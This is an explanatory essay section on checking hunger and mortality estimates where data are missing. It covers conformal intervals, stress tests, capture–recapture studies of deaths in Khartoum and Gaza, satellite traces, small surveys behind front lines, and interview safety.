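Software can leave a case undecided instead of always giving a figure. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) tested this on satellite-based estimates of household wealth in Africa. They had survey data for about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 countries and wanted to know which scored 20 or less on a 100-point wealth index.

Pettersson and colleagues' model was as accurate as the best comparable ones, with an R² of 0.75. But when it had to classify every neighbourhood from a single estimate, it misclassified 20.1% of the poor ones as not poor and 13.3% of the others as poor. The researchers then changed the model to produce a range for each neighbourhood and leave the neighbourhood unclassified if the range crossed the line between poor and not poor. They used neighbourhoods with known wealth to adjust the ranges until both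 error rates were 5%. The model still classified 69.3% of neighbourhoods, and the researchers suggest spending survey money on the rest.

The 5% limit is an average, so the errors can fall mostly on one group. If 40 of 1,000 poor neighbourhoods are under siege, the model could wrongly clear all 40 and ten others and still meet the limit. The limit also assumes that the neighbourhoods used for the adjustment are exchangeable with the new ones, roughly as if someone had drawn both at random from the same pool. The researchers therefore recommend a small, recent survey in each region where an agency uses the model.

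That survey is impossible behind a front line. The safest rule is to leave districts there undecided, even when the range is narrow, and to give undecided districts their own colour on the map so that they do not look safe.

### Recording why each value is missing

A coverage log is a table with a row for each place and period. It records the share of the population covered, the collection date, and the reason for any missing data. The reason matters because a blank can mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported what did. Machefer and colleagues, for example, treat a month without events in ACLED, a conflict database, as peaceful only if it falls after ACLED began covering that country. This avoids counting decades without coverage as peaceful, but if fighting later drives out the people who report attacks, the months without reports still count as peaceful.

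Written descriptions of coverage are easy to get wrong. In their supplement, Kopp and colleagues list Abia among both the surveyed and the unsurveyed Nigerian states. Software could catch such a mistake if the information were in a table.

A log can also show when lost coverage looks like an improvement. Here are four invented districts with 100,000 people each:

| District | In need last year | In need this year | Entry in the log |
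|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 24,000 | Full survey |
| B | 15,000 | 18,000 | Full survey |
| C | 25,000 | 27,000 | Full survey |
| D | 40,000 | No figure | Permit refused |

The total falls from 100,000 to 69,000, and the share of surveyed people in need falls from 25% to 23%. But in the three districts with data for both years, the number rises from 60,000 to 69,000. Software can separate the two effects:

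change in total = change in places present both years + places added − places lost

In this example, the change is 9,000 + 0 − 40,000 = −31,000. The software should warn the planner whenever the reported total and the count for comparable places move in opposite directions. It can also calculate that the true total fell only if fewer than 31,000 people in district D are now in need.

Comparing the same places does not show what happened in D. It is also misleading if a district has data in both years but part of it is missing in one, as when a front line cuts off one zone of the two-zone district. To detect this, the log has to record coverage within each district.

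Someone also has to enter the reasons honestly. An authority that wants to hide hunger can cite "insecurity" when it refuses a permit, and whoever keeps the log may copy that reason down unchecked.

### Damaging the inputs on purpose

In a stress test, a developer makes the inputs worse in a controlled way and watches what changes. For an agency that has to choose where to send food, the ranking of districts can matter more than average accuracy. Suppose it has enough food for two of four districts:

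| Test | North | East | South | West | Districts that get food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as recorded | 34% | 29% | 24% | 18% | North and East |
| All prices three months old | 27% | 28% | 23% | 18% | East and North |
| North's prices deleted | 21% | 29% | 24% | 18% | East and South |
| North's reported attacks halved | 30% | 29% | 24% | 18% | North and East |

Late prices and underreported attacks change the estimates but not the decision. But if North's price reports stop, the decision changes and North loses its food. The agency therefore knows to phone someone in North before acting on a month without prices. Deleting prices in calm districts as well would test for missingness shift, where missing values no longer indicate what they did in training.

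Average scores can miss this kind of failure. Removing the last official classification lowered the F1 scores of some models in Machefer and colleagues' study by up to 20 points, but that drop does not show which districts would have ranked higher or lower.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) developed a systematic version for models in use in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. When monitoring shows that an input is late, missing or altered, they reproduce the fault on older data with known outcomes and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They demonstrated the method on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, using data to which they had added five faults. In one week, a fault that removed customer profiles affected many records but barely reduced accuracy, while a change in how the software coded payments reduced it more.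 The amount of missing data is therefore a poor guide to which gap to fix first.

The same demonstration missed a sharp drop in accuracy in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. None of the faults had caused the drop, so reproducing them could not predict it. In the main experiments, the researchers also removed values at random. A developer of a hunger model should instead remove values where violence or prices are highest, because real reports are likely to stop there.

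A model can be stable without being accurate. One that repeats last year's ranking whatever the inputs would pass all of these tests. The tests also rely on the recorded inputs being correct, so they cannot reveal that an authority lowered North's figures before the developer received them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some newer methods estimate a model's accuracy in places without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proposed one called Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses the model's confidence, such as a 90% probability that a district is not in crisis.

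Suppose a model correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 surveyed districts. The developer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds in exactly 800 of the 1,000, say 70%, and then applies the model to 200 unsurveyed districts. If its confidence is above 70% in 150 of those 200, its estimated accuracy there is 75%. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains that this method counts every answer above the threshold as right and every one below it as wrong.

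Suppose 50 of those 150 districts are under siege, but the model uses prices from calm towns nearby and is 90% confident that each besieged district is not in crisis. The method counts all 50 answers as correct. If all 50 districts are in crisis and the estimate for the other 100 is right, the model's true accuracy is 50%. The method assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way in both groups of districts. This assumption fails when hunger affects which districts have data.

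Garg and colleagues found that their method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on standard tests. They also proved that estimating a model's accuracy on new data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model, so every such method depends on assumptions about how the new data differ from the training data.

Recent results are mixed. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested several methods on artificially altered photographs. The confidence-threshold method's estimates of how well a model recognised each type of object were off by about 17 points on average, or 8.5 with a separate threshold for each type. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that these methods rely on the model's own outputs, which become more biased as the data change. It adds a second, more general model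 as a reference. For a hunger model, this would help only if the second model drew on information about the closed districts that the first lacked.

Another approach, importance weighting, estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled cases by giving more weight to the labelled cases that resemble them. Leest and colleagues tested it on the music service, using the F1 score to measure accuracy. The estimate was off by only 0.01 when the mix of customers changed, but by 0.16 when a software fault replaced the listening records of half the customers with zeros. In the second case, assuming that accuracy had not changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

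Importance weighting assumes that cases with the same recorded inputs have the same chance of each outcome. After the fault, a zero could mean that a customer had stopped listening or that an active customer's records were lost. In a hunger model, a zero for violence could mean that a town is peaceful or that nobody can report from it. When data are missing not at random, surveyed and unsurveyed districts with the same inputs have different levels of hunger, so reweighting the surveyed ones gives a wrong estimate of the model's accuracy.

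### Prediction intervals when data are missing

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new estimate. Suppose a developer sets aside 99 surveyed districts, compares the model's estimates with the survey results, and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is eight points, a range of eight points on either side of a new estimate will contain the survey result at least 90% of the time, provided the new district is exchangeable with the 99. Kopp and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as one way to correct the very narrow intervals that WFP's current method produces.

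*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ranges can be right on average but too narrow for cases with particular inputs missing. Fan, Park and colleagues measured this problem on artificial data with ten inputs in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025). When they filled in the missing values and used the standard method, the ranges contained 90.6% of true values overall, but only 61.8% for the worst combination of missing inputs.

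Fan and colleagues' solution is to judge each case by errors made under the same conditions. For a new district without price data, it works like this:

1. Fill in the blanks in the set-aside districts.
2. Delete the prices from all of them, so that they have the same gap as the new district.
3. Give more weight to the districts that most resemble real ones without prices, because filled-in values are imperfect.
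4. Measure the model's errors, and use the weighted 90th percentile to set the range.

The ranges were about 30% narrower than those from an earlier method and still reached their target. Fan and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if the inputs are missing not at random, as long as the weights are correct. *Beyond Imputation* (November 2026) tests a newer method under similar conditions.

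A developer could easily misread that guarantee, which covers missing inputs but not missing labels. It requires survey results from every set-aside district, and the new district has to come from the same population. If siege keeps survey teams out, none of the 99 districts is besieged, and the developer can't use their errors to judge the error in a besieged one. In the two-zone district, an estimate of 16% with a margin of eight points gives a range of 8% to 24% for the far zone, where the true share is 45%.

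Methods for missing labels need other assumptions. *Propensity-sliced conformal prediction for conditional randomized trials and observational studies* (2024) assumes that labels are missing at random. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) notes that weighted intervals have an exact guarantee when the chance of observing each outcome, or an equivalent ratio, is known. Behind the front line that chance is zero, so there are no observed outcomes to weight.

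*Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) allows labels to be missing not at random, but for data about pairs, such as links in a network. It assumes that swapping the members' names would not change the overall statistical pattern, whereas swapping a besieged town with a calm one would change it.

### A model that passes every check

A model of the two-zone district could pass all of these checks and still give an estimate 29 points too low behind the front line. This could happen if nobody has ever surveyed the far zone and the data supplier fills in its prices from the near zone without marking them as filled in. The developer might test the model by hiding the most dangerous surveyed districts from it, but the errors would be small because none of those districts is under siege. If the labels are also too low, as the bunching test suggests for areas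 near the 20% line, the measured errors may be smaller than the true ones.

The classifier detects no difference between the zones, and the far zone is inside the area of applicability. The log correctly shows that no coverage has been lost since last year. When the developer delays or lowers prices, the estimates for both zones move together and their ranking stays the same. The estimated accuracy is high because the model is confident, and the conformal range contains the right answer in nine out of ten surveyed districts.

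As with the two versions of the district in the previous section, every result would be the same if 16% of people behind the front line really were in Phase 3 or worse.

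## Checking estimates against independent traces

To learn whether 16% or 45% of the people behind the front line are in Phase 3 or worse, an agency needs evidence that would differ between the two cases. Names of the dead, satellite images, a clinic's register or a few interviews might provide it, but a second source improves on the first only if it fails for different reasons.

Suppose two sources each miss one crisis in five. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same crisis 4% of the time. But a phone survey and a crisis map can both stop receiving reports when an attack cuts power to the phone masts. If they always fail together, both miss the same crisis 20% of the time, and the second source makes the planner more confident without catching any more crises.

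Two sources can also disagree without either being wrong. In 2004, the World Health Organization (WHO) found death rates above the emergency threshold in parts of Darfur, while the World Food Programme (WFP) found a rate below it. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to the people and periods each survey covered. WHO interviewed only displaced people and asked about June to August. WFP also included residents, asked about February to September, and averaged its results across the region.

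### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Suppose a hospital has a list of 500 people who died in a district, volunteers have a list of 400, and 100 names are on both. The hospital recorded 100 of the volunteers' 400 deaths, or 25%. If it recorded the same share of all deaths, its 500 names are 25% of the total:

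total = 500 / (100 / 400) = 500 × 400 / 100 = 2,000

The lists contain 800 different people, so about 1,200 deaths are on neither.

This assumes that a death on one list is as likely as any other death to be on the second list. In a crisis, the same visible people often end up on both. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 deaths happened in a town and 1,000 in villages that neither the hospital nor the volunteers could reach. In the town, the hospital recorded half of the deaths and the volunteers independently recorded 40%. The lists still have 500 and 400 names, but now share 200. The estimate is 500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000, which is correct for the town but misses every death in the villages.

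If the volunteers mostly record people who died at home, the overlap will be small and the estimate will instead be too high. Poor matching has the same effect. If different spellings lead analysts to recognise only 50 of the 100 shared names in the original example, the estimate doubles to 4,000.

A third list can expose the problem. Suppose gravediggers in both the town and the villages record a random tenth of all deaths, or 200 names. Only 70 of those names (35%) are also on the hospital's or the volunteers' list. Together, those two lists name 700 different people, so the total is about 700 / 0.35 = 2,000 deaths.

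The gravediggers' list also shows that the hospital's and volunteers' lists are related. The hospital recorded half of the gravediggers' names that the volunteers also had, but only 19% of those the volunteers had missed. This comparison requires a third list because it includes names missing from both of the others.

But if the gravediggers also worked only in the town, their list would have 100 names, 70 of them on the other lists, and the estimate would fall back to 1,000. The three lists would look independent. More lists let analysts estimate how the lists are related, but not how many deaths had no chance of getting on any of them.

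### Deaths in Khartoum State

Sudan's system for registering deaths was already weak when war began in April 2023, and the fighting effectively halted it in contested areas. Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues (2025), in *War-time mortality in Sudan*, built three lists of the dead from outside the country. They shared one survey publicly on social media and another through private networks, where participants invited people they knew. For the third list, they collected obituaries from about 150 social media pages. They reduced the 6,715 records to 4,884 different people, of whom 2,718 had died in Khartoum State and had enough details for the analysis.

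With three lists, an analyst can build eight models, which differ in which pairs of lists are treated as related. Dahab and colleagues discarded models with implausible results and averaged the rest, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. They also let the chance of being listed depend on the month and cause of death, and on how often a person's name had come up.

An estimated 61,202 people died in Khartoum State between April 2023 and June 2024, including 26,024 from violence. About 95% of the deaths were on none of the three lists used for the estimate. Because so much of the total comes from the model, the uncertainty is very large, with a 95% range of 22,286 to 209,151.

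Matching names was difficult because many records were incomplete and a few names, such as Mohamed and Ahmed, are very common. The estimate ranged from about 21,000 to 211,000 depending on how strictly the researchers matched records. Under the more plausible matching rules, the estimated total was fairly stable, but the estimate of violent deaths still ranged from about 7,000 to 26,000.

The researchers compared their estimate of violent deaths in Khartoum with the 20,178 that the conflict database ACLED had recorded for all of Sudan. The comparison suggests that many killings went unrecorded, but the low end of their range, 12,571, is below ACLED's figure.

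The study estimated a death rate of 9.7 per 1,000 people a year, compared with a pre-war national rate of 6.5. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where the study was based, described this as a 50% rise, but the estimate's range of 3.5 to 33.1 includes the pre-war rate. Maysoon Dahab told Radio Dabanga that the main difficulty was knowing how many people had lived in Khartoum before the war and how many remained.

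All three lists depended on people with online connections, so they probably missed many of the same deaths. Children under 15 made up only 1.6–5% of the names on each list, which the researchers consider implausibly low even after allowing for the many women and children who had left Khartoum. Outside Khartoum state, they had too few names to estimate a total using capture–recapture, including in some of the places where an independent count mattered most. They had 219 names for the whole of Darfur, where 69% of the recorded deaths were from violence.

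### Deaths in Gaza

Jamaluddine and colleagues published a similar analysis of Gaza in The Lancet in January 2025. They estimated that 64,260 people had died from injuries by 30 June 2024, according to LSHTM's announcement, *Gaza*. The Gaza health ministry had reported 37,877, which is 41% below the estimate. The estimate is 70% higher than the ministry's count, although The Lancet's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, calls it "41% higher".

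One list came from the ministry's hospital morgues, one from the ministry's online form for reporting deaths, and one from obituaries on social media. Because the ministry produced the first two, a family that distrusted it might have avoided both, while a well-connected family's dead might have appeared on all three.

Patrick Ball, one of the statisticians who had criticised the use of text messages to map damage in Haiti, called the study strong. But in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, he suggested a range of 47,457 to 88,332 instead of a single figure, to cover all the models' results. Mike Spagat, an expert on war deaths, was convinced that the ministry's count was too low but thought the paper understated the uncertainty.

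Spagat then helped run a survey that did not use the ministry's lists. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 2,000 households about what had happened to 9,729 people since the day before the war.

| | Capture–recapture | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths up to | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated deaths from injury or violence | 64,260 | 75,200 |
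| 95% range | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Ministry's count for the same period | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Ministry's count below the estimate by | 41% | 35% |

The totals cover different periods, but the size of the undercount is similar. This agreement is much better support than agreement between two analyses of the same lists would be, because the survey does not depend on name matching or on how the lists are related.

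However, both studies probably miss some deaths from attacks that kill a whole family. There may be nobody left to fill in the ministry's form, and the survey could only include households with a living member aged 16 or older.

Spagat and colleagues' interviewers could not enter North Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where some 449,000 to 494,000 people remained. They interviewed people displaced from those areas instead, so their estimates depend on the assumption that those who left and those who stayed had similar death rates. The team calculated that higher death rates in the closed areas could raise the estimates by 7–27%.

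The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin object that one interview team recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths. Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* reports that they also found interviews outside the assigned areas and too few in side streets. The survey's authors told the critics they had noticed and discussed the anomalies early on, according to The Jewish Chronicle, but the critics say the paper contains no sign of this.

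Spagat and colleagues had already reported that leaving that team out lowers the estimate to 64,100, with a range of 54,100 to 74,100. By that estimate, the ministry's count is about 23% too low instead of 35%. They attribute the team's results to the places it covered, including heavily attacked areas and shelters that gave priority to families with casualties. Removing one team does not answer the objection about side streets, which could apply to the other teams too.

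A later model of deaths in Gaza should not count as a third confirmation. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its assumption about how many deaths go unreported partly on the capture–recapture study, so its estimates would probably have the same error if that study were wrong.

### Repeated reports of one incident

Analysts can also use overlap among reports to estimate how readily people report a problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg did this with 223,416 requests about New York street trees in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022). They proved that, without information on duplicates, analysts cannot tell from reports whether a place has few incidents or people there rarely report them.

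The first report of a fallen tree establishes that it exists. The researchers then count further reports until an inspector or crew arrives, or until a fixed period ends. They leave out the first report because every recorded incident has one, even where people seldom report. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, then:

reports per day = further reports / days observed after the first report

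Suppose Hillside and Harbour, the neighbourhoods from the earlier example, each have 100 reported road blockages. Officials observe the blockages in each neighbourhood for a total of 500 days, counting each blockage's days separately. They receive 50 further reports from Hillside, or 0.1 per blockage per day, and 25 from Harbour, or 0.05. The average time to a blockage's first report is therefore ten days in Hillside and 20 days in Harbour.

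If an unreported blockage lasts ten days before residents clear it, the chance of at least one report in that time is 63% in Hillside (1 − e^(−0.1 × 10)) and 39% in Harbour. The 100 reported blockages in each place then imply totals of about 158 in Hillside and 254 in Harbour.

In New York, Liu and colleagues estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days to get its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. They checked the method using Tropical Storm Isaias, which brought down trees at a roughly known time in August 2020. The estimated and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88 when averaged over groups of similar incidents, but only 0.20 for individual incidents, so the method is better for comparing neighbourhoods than for predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

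A tree that nobody reports adds nothing to the calculation. If half of Harbour's blockages are on streets where every phone is dead, the method either treats those blockages as if people could report them at the same rate as the rest or leaves out the streets. The method also needs independent witnesses. Many strangers may see a collapsed bridge, but only a family and its neighbours may know that the family has stopped eating. Crisis mappers could still use the method for damaged roads and bridges if they kept duplicate reports instead of deleting them.

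Inspections on a fixed schedule can find problems that nobody reports. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined New York residents' reports with official inspections covering streets, parks, rats and other matters. It excluded inspections prompted by residents' reports, because those would have the same gaps as the reports. Estimates from a model trained on both sources correlated with the inspection results 5.3 times as strongly as estimates from a model trained on reports alone. An aid agency would have a similar check if it visited randomly chosen villages as well as those that request help.

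### Graves, lights, crops and clinics

Satellites can photograph places that survey teams can't enter, and a clinic may keep records for reasons unrelated to a hunger survey. These traces can be gathered without interviews, but each has several possible causes.

| Trace | Change that could indicate hunger | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Burials in satellite images | More new graves | Fighting, an epidemic, or families from elsewhere using the cemetery |
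| Lights at night | Less light | Damaged power lines, a fuel shortage, people leaving, or residents hiding from air strikes |
| Crops | Bare or unharvested fields | Drought, mines, a change of crop, or farmers leaving |
| Market activity | Fewer stalls and vehicles | A different market day, a move indoors, or a closed road |
| Clinic admissions | More malnourished children | A new screening campaign, or the closure of another clinic |

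A reassuring signal can mislead in the same way. A town may be bright at night because soldiers have generators, and fields may be green because weeds have overgrown them. An armed group can seize a good harvest. A market may look busy because families are selling their belongings to buy food.

Burials come closest to measuring the death rate, one of the conditions for Famine. At the threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, there would be 240 deaths in 30 days among the 40,000 people in the far zone of the two-zone district. Suppose satellite images taken 30 days apart show 120 new graves. If each death produces one visible grave, the rate is one per 10,000 a day, half the threshold. But if half the population has left, or if families bury half of their dead at home, the rate is two. If instead shelling killed half of the people in the new graves, those deaths don't count towards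 the Famine threshold, and the rate is 0.5.

Deaths also come late in a famine. Lumey and colleagues argue that even a large rise in deaths can fall short of the official threshold (Columbia Mailman School, *Outdated Mortality Benchmarks Risk Missing Early Signs of Famine*). In major Dutch cities in March 1945, infant deaths were four times their pre-war level and deaths at ages one to four had risen sevenfold, but neither increase would meet today's IPC threshold for young children. Finding few new graves in a cemetery therefore does not rule out Phase 3, in which many people need help long before they are at risk of dying.

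Clinic admissions depend partly on how many days the clinic was open. Suppose a clinic's monthly admissions of malnourished children fall from 200 to 80, but fighting also cut its opening days from 25 to 10. The clinic admitted eight children per open day in both months. Need could still have risen if the hungriest families could no longer make the journey.

Clinic figures can also change before they reach an analyst. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* reports that in three regions of Ethiopia in 2023, vaccination figures in the health database were 6–16% higher than those in the clinics' own registers. Informants said some staff had neglected record-keeping and others might have inflated the figures. Checking the database against the registers can expose these differences, but it cannot reveal children who never reached a clinic.

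Several traces can also have a single cause. If most people leave a besieged town, its lights dim, its market shrinks and its clinic admits fewer children. A model could treat these as three signs of hunger when all three result from people leaving. Analysts should look for a trace that would distinguish hunger from departure. People who leave should appear as arrivals elsewhere, while hunger among those who stay should raise the clinic's admissions per day it is open, as long as families can still reach it.

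### Two hundred interviews behind the front line

The best check is to interview a random sample of the people the original survey missed. This measures hunger directly, and even a small sample can be very informative.

Without data from the far zone, the district's share in Phase 3 or worse can be anywhere from 9.6% to 49.6%. Suppose an agency randomly selects 200 of the 40,000 people there, and finds that 90 of them (45%) are in Phase 3 or worse. The 95% margin of error is:

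1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

The far zone makes up 40% of the population, so this adds only 2.8 points of uncertainty to the district's figure. The estimate is 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 45% = 27.6%, with a range of 24.8% to 30.4%. The 200 interviews narrowed the range from 40 points to about 5.5.

| Interviews in the far zone | Range for the far zone | Range for the district |
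|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 9.6–49.6% |
| 50 | 31–59% | 22.1–33.1% |
| 200 | 38–52% | 24.8–30.4% |
| 1,000 | 42–48% | 26.4–28.8% |

The first row gives the bounds without any assumption about the far zone. The other rows give 95% confidence intervals for a sample in which 45% are in need, assuming the near zone's figure is correct. Even 50 interviews would be enough to put this district in Phase 3.

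The agency can decide in advance how it will use the result. The tipping point for Phase 3 is 26% of people in the far zone. If the survey finds 65 or more of the 200 in need, the whole confidence interval is above 26%. If it finds 40 or fewer, the whole interval is below 26%. If it finds between 41 and 64, the agency would need to do more interviews or make a decision that allows for either phase.

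Real surveys are less precise because interviewers usually visit clusters of neighbouring homes, and neighbours tend to have similar access to food. If clustering makes 200 interviews only as informative as 100 independent ones, the district's range widens to 23.7–31.5%.

People who cannot be reached matter more. If interviewers find only 140 of the 200, and 63 of those (45%) are in need, the share of the full sample in need could be anywhere from 31.5% to 61.5%, depending on how many of the other 60 are in need. With sampling error included, the district's range is about 19.6% to 36.9%, which no longer quite guarantees Phase 3. The agency would learn more by trying again to reach those 60 than by replacing them with 60 people who are easier to find.

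If an agency has no population list from which to choose people at random, staff could pick random buildings from a satellite image and ask local responders to visit them. If the responders went only to families they already help, the sample would leave out everyone else. Phone interviews avoid travel but miss people without a working phone, so the agency would still need some visits.

Relatives outside the closed area can also provide information. In the Khartoum study, anyone aged 18 or older could report a death they knew of in Sudan. The researchers recruited participants with help from the Emergency Response Rooms, volunteer groups that organise local aid. A cousin abroad may know that someone has died but not what the family ate last week, so these reports are more useful for counting deaths than for estimating the share of people in Phase 3 or worse.

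### Going back to test old forecasts

When a closed area opens, a survey can test the forecasts made while it was closed. The survey should include people who lived there at the time but have since left. Suppose 15,000 of the far zone's 40,000 people flee before survey teams can enter, and the hungriest leave first. A survey of only the remaining 25,000 could understate how hungry the original population was, making a forecast that was too low look accurate.

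The Gaza survey asked each household who its members were on 6 October 2023 and what had happened to each of them since. An agency could ask the same questions starting from the date of a forecast. People can usually remember a death, a birth or the sale of an animal, especially if interviewers relate it to a holiday or a battle, but not what they ate in a normal week. A later survey can therefore test a forecast of deaths fairly well, but can test a forecast of food consumption only indirectly.

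The agency also needs a dated copy of the forecast and a record of any aid that arrived, since food may have prevented the crisis the model predicted. Even a good test applies only to places that have opened. Areas that remain closed may be under harsher sieges, so the same model could do worse there.

### Safety and consent

Asking questions can endanger both the interviewer and the respondent. An authority that hides hunger may punish people who report it, and someone answering by phone may be overheard. Dahab and colleagues warn that fear of reprisal, trauma or distrust could have kept people from reporting deaths. Sudan had no functioning ethics committee during their study, so only LSHTM's committee reviewed it. The researchers obtained written consent through the online questionnaire and directed respondents to mental health support.

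In Gaza, interviewers obtained spoken consent and told families that taking part would bring no material benefit. This reduces the incentive to exaggerate and makes it easier for families who fear losing aid to refuse. Supervisors tracked the teams by GPS to protect them and to check where they worked. The critics later used GPS data to question the sampling, but the coordinates could also lead an armed group to a family that had answered questions. An agency may therefore have to let trusted outsiders inspect exact locations without publishing them.

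Local responders can reach people whom foreign staff cannot, but they have to live under the authority afterwards. An agency should not ask them to take a risk that it considers too great for its own employees. Satellite images put no interviewer in danger, but the people in them have not consented, and a published map of graves or hidden markets could help someone attack them. If nobody can ask questions safely in the far zone, the agency has to decide with a range of 9.6% to 49.6%.
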